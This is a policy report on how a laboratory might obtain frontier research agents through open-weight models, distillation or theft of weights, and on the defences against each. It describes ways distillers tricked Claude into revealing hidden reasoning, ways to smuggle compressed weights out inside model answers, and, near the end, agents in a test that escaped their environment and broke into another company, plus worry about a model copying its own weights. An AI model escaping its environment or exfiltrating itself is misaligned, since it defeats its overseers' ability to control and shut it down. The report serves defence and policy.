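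### Results on research tasks

Some benchmarks test AI research more directly. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce a leading machine-learning paper from scratch. MLE-bench Lite measures how often an agent would win a medal on problems in the style of machine-learning competitions. METR uses a third benchmark, RE-Bench, in measuring time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete successfully half the time.

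According to the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the last open-weight model METR had added by mid-August 2026 was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. Its time horizon was just under an hour, compared with about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was three months older. Kimi K2 Thinking was roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so it lagged by more than eight months. The true gap may have been a little smaller, because METR runs open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

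Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are much newer, and scores that compare them with GPT-6 Astra on these research benchmarks are hard to find. Cost only partly explains this. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a full evaluation on PaperBench's 20 papers costs about $832 and describes this as a real limit on repeated testing, but the median OpenAI researcher spends about three times that much on agents in a day.

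An older comparison, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, uses WeirdML, a set of unfamiliar machine-learning coding problems. On these problems, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had a capable open counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, after only four months, although R1 did not fully catch up.

The better evidence for late 2026 comes from related kinds of work. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gives agents data and tools and checks whether they reach the published results of recent biomedical studies. GLM-5.3 passed 81% of the 25 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 95%.

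*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper introducing a new family of open models, includes a test that scores models on the share of issues they find. GLM-5.3 found 51.5%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.1's 51.9%, but GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%. Six open models together found 526 distinct issues, fewer than the 555 that Astra found alone. On this test, a laboratory that lost access to Fable 5.1 could have switched to GLM-5.3 with almost no change in results, but switching from Astra to GLM-5.3 would have meant finding about a third fewer issues.

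Open models' performance seems to drop more than closed models' without a written method. *NIBench* (2026) tested agents on brain-imaging analysis with and without a written protocol. Without it, the best closed-model score fell from 0.994 to 0.949, and the best open-model score fell from 0.845 to 0.658. Choosing a method is a large part of research, so a similar gap in AI research would matter a lot. However, the open models tested were fairly small ones that the researchers could run locally, and their size may explain much of the drop.

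On some tasks, the gap almost disappears. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on threat intelligence, which includes writing rules that detect hackers. The best open model scored within 0.04 of the best closed one on every measure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. In their view, by contrast, nobody used the celebrated DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

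An open agent is probably already an adequate substitute for routine, well-specified work. The evidence is thinner and less favourable for work that requires judgement about what to try.

### The hardware

A laboratory still needs chips to run an open model. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, about the size of Xiaomi's open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, takes up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per weight. One copy fits on a server with eight 141-gigabyte chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and leaves 78 gigabytes free.

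One byte per weight is a realistic assumption. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in this compressed form, which its developer, Z.ai, also seems to use for its own customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that compression had not made the model much worse. Larger models need more servers. GLM-5.3 has 743 billion weights and fits easily on one such server, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and would need three.

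One copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, but each agent also needs memory for the text it is working on. At 5 gigabytes per agent, an invented but plausible figure, the spare 78 gigabytes are enough for 15 agents. Two servers that share one copy have 1,206 gigabytes left over, enough for 241 agents.

At that rate, the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work in August would need 125 pairs of servers, or 2,000 chips, for memory alone. The real number would be higher, because the chips also have to produce text fast enough for all those agents, and the experiments that the agents launch need chips of their own.

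A university department with one server can run a handful of research agents that no supplier can switch off, but it would need a data centre to run thousands. Limits on chips can therefore restrict how many agents a laboratory runs even after limits on model access have failed. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US close the gaps in its chip controls.

Those who don't own servers can rent them or pay a hosting company to run the model. A host can refuse a customer just as Anthropic can, but any other host can offer the same model. Running these models is also cheap. AISI estimated that a hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the $2,400 that OpenAI's median researcher spends in a day, a laboratory could buy 28 such runs on Opus 4.6 or about 2,000 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a program can check a task's score, many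 cheap attempts may make up for a weaker model, but they help much less when a person has to read every result.

### Whether developers will keep publishing

If every developer stopped publishing weights today, the models already downloaded would keep working, but their lag behind the frontier would grow by about a month each month.

There is little sign of this in China, where Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all published large models in 2026. Elsewhere, Nvidia released its first flagship open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June, as Interconnects noted. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, shared the top score on one measure in the threat-intelligence test.

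Some companies have become less open. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through an API. Alibaba also limited Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus to API access, while publishing the weights of smaller models. It may since have changed this policy. The threat-intelligence test lists Qwen3.8-2.4T as an open model, and it is apparently very large, judging by its name.

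Commercial incentives could explain both patterns. A company that trails the leaders loses little by publishing a model, and it gains users who might never have paid for a second-best service. Publishing costs it much more once its model is good enough to sell at frontier prices. Z.ai may soon have to decide whether to keep publishing. It earned $105 million in 2025, and investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, so they presumably expect it to have many more paying customers. Nvidia has less reason to stop publishing because it sells the chips that open models run on.

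Progress in open-weight models may also slow if closed developers get better at preventing distillation. Still, keeping research agents from outsiders would require every capable developer to stop publishing model weights.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open-weight models value them partly for practical reasons. AISI worries about their misuse but acknowledges that organisations can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is impossible without access to model weights.

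Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, doubts that one private company will keep control of a technology as important as AI. He expects governments to want it either under their own control or open to everybody, and he thinks an open ecosystem is much safer. His argument is especially strong for automated research, because if only three companies have good research agents, they could pull further ahead of everyone else. Open models are the main thing that lets outsiders compete.

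The central objection to open-weight releases is that a developer can't undo one that turns out to be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. If the model had been hosted, its developer could have looked for such behaviour and closed the accounts involved. In AI research, the equivalent danger is that a laboratory with poor safeguards uses an open agent to build a more capable model and no supplier is in a position to notice.

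The two sides also disagree about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both arguments are about hacking, whereas automated research has no obvious defender who benefits from having the same agent as the attacker, except perhaps the safety researcher.

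Papadatos proposes that the industry not publish dangerous capabilities. This could work for a narrow skill that most users don't need, but it would be very hard to apply to AI research, which relies on the same programming ability that makes a model useful to everybody else.

Another option is to delay releasing the weights, which would give defenders more time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before an open model can exploit them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. In between, AISI and CAISI tested the model and published their results. Eleven days were enough for a preliminary check of its hacking skills, but testing whether an agent can carry out a long research project would take longer.

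Governments could also make release conditional on passing such tests. In the US, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Extending it would cover Nvidia's models, but the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which an American rule wouldn't bind. Fist and colleagues suggest using the US government's AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Those guidelines could include conditions on open release.

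Any such condition could apply to only a few models. A model that is weaker than GLM-5.3 in every respect gives the Beijing laboratory nothing it can't already download, so only a model that would become the best open model in some respect needs the delay or the test.

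## Copying a model through its outputs

If GLM-5.3 isn't good enough, the Beijing laboratory can try to improve it through distillation, which means training it on a better model's answers. The better model is called the teacher, and GLM-5.3 is the student. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but they object when a competitor distils a model they sell as a service.

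### Four ways to learn from another model

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the training program calculates a loss:

*L* = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

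Here *p*(*v*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree on every token. Otherwise the program adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. (Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that the student learned more from the unlikely options.)

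Suppose a text reads "the run crashed because the chip ran out of". The teacher might give "memory" 90%, "space" 8% and "power" 2%, and the student can learn from all three numbers. An API customer usually gets only the word "memory". Some APIs report probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but the formula requires the probabilities of all tokens. Nathan Lambert therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this form of distillation isn't possible through an API.

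An API customer can still train the student on the teacher's written answers. The loss at each position is then −log *q*(*y*), where *y* is the token the teacher produced. Averaged over enough answers, this loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so both methods have the same target. But each written answer carries much less information. The student would need hundreds of continuations of the crash sentence to learn that "power" has a probability of about 2%.

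The same method works on longer records. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer, and an agent transcript also contains the agent's commands, the results of those commands and the agent's corrections. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full reasoning, but they have to send the agent's commands to the customer because the customer's harness runs them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as normally visible to users.

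The teacher can also act as a grader in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The student writes several attempts at a task, and the teacher scores each one against a list of criteria. This also works through an API, since the teacher returns scores the same way it returns any other answer.

### What carries over to a research agent

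A student model can learn a great deal from another model's complete reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) trained an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

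In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) used far less data. They trained another version of the Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score rose from 8 to 15 of the 30 AIME problems. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the student probably knew most of it already and learned to work at length before answering. A weaker student would have had less to build on. Fist and colleagues similarly note that the smaller a student is compared with its teacher, the less it benefits.

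Copying may transfer a research agent's skill less fully than skill at competition problems, which have short answers that a program can check. In the arithmetic experiment, the agent halved the batch size for both runs to keep the comparison fair, then proposed repeating them from several starting points. A student trained on thousands of transcripts of such work can pick up both habits. But it will also make mistakes that the teacher rarely makes, such as sorting the data by the wrong column, and few transcripts will show how to recover.

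The student can only learn that by practising on its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating these attempts uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Suppose the laboratory sets 100,000 research tasks and the student tries each one 16 times, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. The laboratory then has to generate 32 billion tokens on its own chips. If each attempt also launches a one-chip-hour experiment, the laboratory needs another 1.6 million chip-hours.

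Fist and colleagues argue that distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from the expensive reinforcement learning that American companies have already paid for. DeepSeek's experiment supports this for a fairly small student model, which improved more from training on R1's solutions than from its own reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek thought that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. So the Beijing laboratory can probably produce a competent agent faster by copying than by training one from scratch, but would need its own chips to keep improving it.

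A student model isn't always worse than its teacher. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic's good distillation from Opus. However, Anthropic had full access to Opus and plenty of chips for further training.

### The price of a million transcripts

At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, as Interconnects noted. Suppose the Beijing laboratory wants a million agent transcripts, each with 50,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. Before discounts, it would pay $500,000 for input and $1 million for output, or $1.50 per transcript. If it throws away half the transcripts because the agent failed, each usable one costs $3.

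The million transcripts contain 20 billion output tokens, as many as a fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build. He thinks ten times as many would be very reasonable.

Training the student on the transcripts would cost much less than buying them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token. A student that uses 32 billion weights per token would therefore need about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations to train on 70 billion tokens. At 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, one chip would take about 9,300 hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $3 an hour.

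The laboratory could also use Fable 5 to grade the student's 1.6 million practice attempts. This would cost $360,000 if each grading request had 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Fable 5 would have to remain available throughout training, so a sudden ban could interrupt the training.

These sums are small for an established AI company. The $1.5 million for transcripts is about 1.4% of what Z.ai earned in 2025. It is harder for the laboratory to keep its accounts open long enough to spend the money.

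### The allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
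| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Some of the requests were for reasoning as well as finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step, which gets around the real reasoning being hidden. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, distillers may also want Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for their own reinforcement learning.

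Anthropic's best evidence of intent concerns MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest customers also switch to new models quickly, so this alone proves little. But the campaign also matched MiniMax's product plans, which makes the accusation more convincing.

Anthropic is well placed to count the requests it received. Linking those requests to a company requires inference from records that its post describes but doesn't include. The effect on the companies' models is even harder to establish, because that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the two. Only the accused companies have the models and data to do that.

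Lambert doubts that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a large model. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but says that using it well is a research problem in itself, since training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. By contrast, Fist and colleagues cite a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The industry has an interest in a high figure, and Lambert thinks the effect would be hard to measure in months.

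OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's outputs to build an imitation without safety limits, and that the activity had continued, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يدرس عقوبات على شركات صينية تنسخ نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Google has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in arguing that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced abilities faster and at lower cost.

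*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The timing makes a large contribution from Fable 5 less likely, though not impossible. Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left Moonshot less than three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. The White House also says that Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service, which would help explain K3's abilities even without distillation.

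Anthropic added Z.ai to its list in October, claiming that the company had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also claimed that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had been routed to Claude, including one linked to the Chinese military, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Nearly all the published detail about these campaigns comes from the accusers, who compete with the companies they accuse.

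### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have put most of their recent effort into protecting reasoning traces. Claude's API returns the reasoning in an encrypted block that the customer can't read. The customer's harness sends the block back with the next request so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. Distillers found that they could get Claude to print the reasoning by editing the part of the conversation before the block.

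Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that makes the API return an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before the block have changed. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all accounts. On Fable 5.1 and several other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most abuse. On some models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use the block, which stops distillers from moving their transcripts to a new account after a ban.

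Honest developers of research agents also edit conversations. An agent that works for six days produces more text than a model can take in at once, so its harness replaces the older steps with a summary. That edit can now cause an error unless the developer adopts Anthropic's summarising tool, rewrites the harness, or lets the API drop the affected reasoning. If the API drops the reasoning, Claude has to work without it and may use many more tokens. Researchers also can't read an agent's full reasoning to find out why it chose a bad experiment.

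The protection seems to work. OpenAI ran automated attacks that tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning. On average, 54% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If attempts are independent, an attacker now needs about 500 attempts per success instead of two. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data than before.

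In June, Lambert had suggested that developers couldn't fully stop these leaks without making their models much less intelligent. The new results count against that, but both companies tested their own defences, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic doesn't know how long its own will hold.

Anthropic's figure also concerns reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show how many ordinary answers and agent commands distillers still collect. A laboratory can train a model on those too, though the model probably learns less from them than from reasoning tokens.

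### Limits, detection and filters

Usage limits on each account would hardly have slowed the February campaigns, which averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses a coding agent heavily could easily send that many requests in a week.

To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for signs of coordination, such as thousands of similar prompts from accounts with the same payment method. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic. Resellers make detection harder by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the most common routes for false accounts, so students and small companies now have to give more proof that they are genuine.

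When Fable 5's distillation filter falls back to Opus 4.8, the distiller still gets answers, but from a weaker model. Anthropic has since added a two-stage filter to catch attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so a research team whose agents send 10,000 harmless requests a day could have up to ten blocked.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. To combine the two companies' figures, suppose that 499 of every 500 attempts to extract a reasoning trace fail, and that each failure costs $0.50 for 50,000 input tokens. One stolen trace would then cost about $250. A million would cost $250 million, which might well be more than it would cost to train a good agent some other way.

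Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic by turning distillers away. That is several times Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns, so either distillation had grown a great deal or much of the traffic came from the resellers' other customers.

A developer could also alter its model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. In February Anthropic said it was developing such safeguards and that they wouldn't make Claude worse for legitimate customers. This is hard to do with code, because customers need programs that work, and a working program is also a good training example. Quietly making answers worse would bring back the distrust that Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research caused in June.

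Filtering for dangerous subjects doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also apply to hacking. The same is probably true of AI research, because an agent that gets better at ordinary debugging also gets better at debugging a training run.

If one company improves its defences, distillers may move to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic also passes technical clues to cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing information could help catch a laboratory that moves between suppliers, but an honest start-up that is wrongly accused could lose access to all three companies' models.

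The most drastic defence is to stop selling API access and offer the best models only inside the developer's own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will do this soon, because the API is too important to its business. Ending API access would also take the models away from honest companies that build their own research agents.

### Sanctions, bills and Recommendation 17

In April the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). By mid-October the government hadn't put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

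A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions against them. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 15 November 2026) still urged the government to pass the bill and pursue Entity List sanctions. Sanctions might deter a company that depends on American chips or foreign customers, but they would have less effect on one that uses false accounts and Chinese chips, since Anthropic already refuses to serve it.

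The Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from a list of Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them through methods such as distillation. The developers would lose some customers, but the ban wouldn't stop them from copying Claude.

Recommendation 17 of the Institute for Progress paper by Fist and colleagues asks for three things:

- **Tighter chip controls.** A laboratory with fewer chips has to train a smaller student, which gains less from a large teacher. Since 19 November a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. As Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported, a proposed Senate amendment to the defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful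 chips to China, but the House version had no comparable provision.
- **Legal protection for sharing information.** Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. Fist and colleagues want official guidance that makes clear what is allowed, and a law to make the protection permanent. They support the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff. The companies began sharing information without waiting for it.
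- **Common guidelines.** CAISI would work with companies to raise the minimum standard of defence across the industry. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would give a similar task to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the standards would be voluntary, and the bill sets no deadline for developing them. It went to the House science committee.

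Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before new members take their seats in January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Of the three measures, only chip controls would still constrain the Beijing laboratory after it had collected its transcripts. They could limit how large a student model the laboratory trains and how many research tasks it uses in that training.

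## Theft of model weights

The Beijing laboratory wouldn't need to train a student model on Fable 5's answers if it could steal Fable 5's weights. Fist and colleagues call model weights "the crown jewels" and think that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal them. Nobody needs to steal open-weight models, because anyone can download them.

### What a thief gets and still lacks

A laboratory that stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. As with a downloaded open model, the laboratory could run it without the server's filters and train away any refusals, and the developer couldn't see or stop how it was used. The laboratory could also read the model's hidden reasoning and calculate its probability for every token, so it could use the original form of distillation to make a smaller, cheaper copy.

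According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts fit together, and the thief might work it out from the weights. Running 30,000 agents on an open model of about a trillion weights takes at least 2,000 chips for memory alone, by the earlier estimate.

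The thief also lacks the training code and the developer's know-how, and the developer is probably already training its next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how, unlike weights, is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

A stolen research agent could help fill these gaps. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without assembling a talented research workforce. Today's agents probably couldn't replace such a workforce, judging by the two papers that the Princeton team's reviewers rejected. But the Beijing laboratory already has researchers, and a stolen agent would help them work faster.

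Stolen weights give a laboratory an advantage only until open models catch up. If open models are seven months behind on agent work, a laboratory that steals a frontier model one month after its release has about six months' advantage over users of open models. It gains more if it steals the model before release.

### Routes in, and five levels of security

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. A thief might break into the company's computers, use stolen passwords, find a poorly protected copy, tamper with a supplier's product, walk into the building, or bribe an employee. The list also includes distillation. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. A company has to defend against all of them, because even excellent software security won't stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

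RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Only certain staff can reach the weights, and the system logs their access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
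| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their ordinary operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights that aren't serving customers stay on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

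Some developers may have had trouble meeting much lower security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common. Storing weights this way would not meet SL2.

The SL5 Task Force has since drafted requirements for the top level. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It names an AI laboratory close to fully automating its research as a primary use case. In the draft design, the developer's research network has no connection to the outside world. The weights sit inside that network in even more isolated "weight enclaves", and agents run their experiments outside the enclaves.

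The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and better chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on the server's main processor, so they may fail if an attacker controls it. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

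### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are hard to steal over a network partly because the files are so large. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A developer that limits the rate of outgoing data therefore gives its security team more time to notice a theft, even if the thief has already broken in.

Thieves can respond by compressing the weights. Companies already compress models so that they run more cheaply, but a thief can go further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, replaced groups of weights with the closest entries in a small codebook, then retrained the damaged model to recover its abilities. They estimate that thieves could compress models by 16 to 100 times with little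 loss. This is how long a one-terabyte model would take to leave:

| Limit on outgoing data | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |

A shorter transfer also gives the developer fewer chances to catch the thief. If the chance of detection is *p* each day and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 2% daily chance of detection, a 93-day theft succeeds 15% of the time and a six-day theft 89% of the time.

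The evidence for compression by 16 times comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, which lost 1.6% on a test of general knowledge. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to about a tenth of its size and given much less retraining, scored 48.5% on the same test, whereas its developer had reported about 70% for the original. The figure of 100 times is more speculative. It is based on how closely the compressed weights of a larger model matched the originals, and the researchers didn't test how well that model worked. But their results suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and frontier models are far larger than any of these.

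A strict enough limit on outgoing data works even against extreme compression. One of RAND's suggestions is to let researchers run any code on a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take 285 years, or nearly three years if the thief compressed it 100 times. Another suggestion is looser and gives each of up to 50 accounts a gigabyte a month. A thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to steal the full terabyte, but only about five and a half weeks after compressing it 16 times. RAND partly anticipated this by advising companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look.

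A server that answers customers can't have such a strict limit on outgoing data, because it has to send the answers, and a thief who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking the answers on a second, trusted server. A model uses a pseudo-random number to choose each token. If the second server repeats the calculation with the same number, it should nearly always choose the same token. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some tokens, which creates mismatches. Unaltered answers also produce a few mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so a careful thief can still hide a little data among them.

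The researchers tested the method on open models with up to 30 billion weights. They estimate that, with a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, the method would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then, an open model might be nearly as good. But if the thief also compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size, 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks.

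Research agents make limits on outgoing data harder to set, because they write so much. At the earlier estimate of up to 240 million tokens a day, the median OpenAI researcher's agents could write about a gigabyte of text daily. A thousand such researchers could produce a terabyte a day, as much data as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside, or having the model send out only experiment plans for less capable models to carry out. The second option would give up some of the benefit of having the best agent.

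Transfer limits also hinder training one model across several sites, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. The draft standard would require companies to use encrypted disks to move any data above the limit. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

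### Known leaks and the 2026 incidents

By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems, because people outside the company already had the weights.

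The lack of a publicly confirmed theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company may also not know that its weights have been copied, since the original files are still there.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three similar incidents. The OpenAI agents still ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could shut them down once it knew about the break-in. Fist and colleagues worry that a future model could copy its own weights to rented servers, where its developer could not switch it off.

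Security teams can view a research agent as a possible insider threat, because it works inside the company's network, often with permission to run code, and may be skilled at hacking. Thiergart and colleagues think that many defences against attacks by states would also hinder such an agent, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models.

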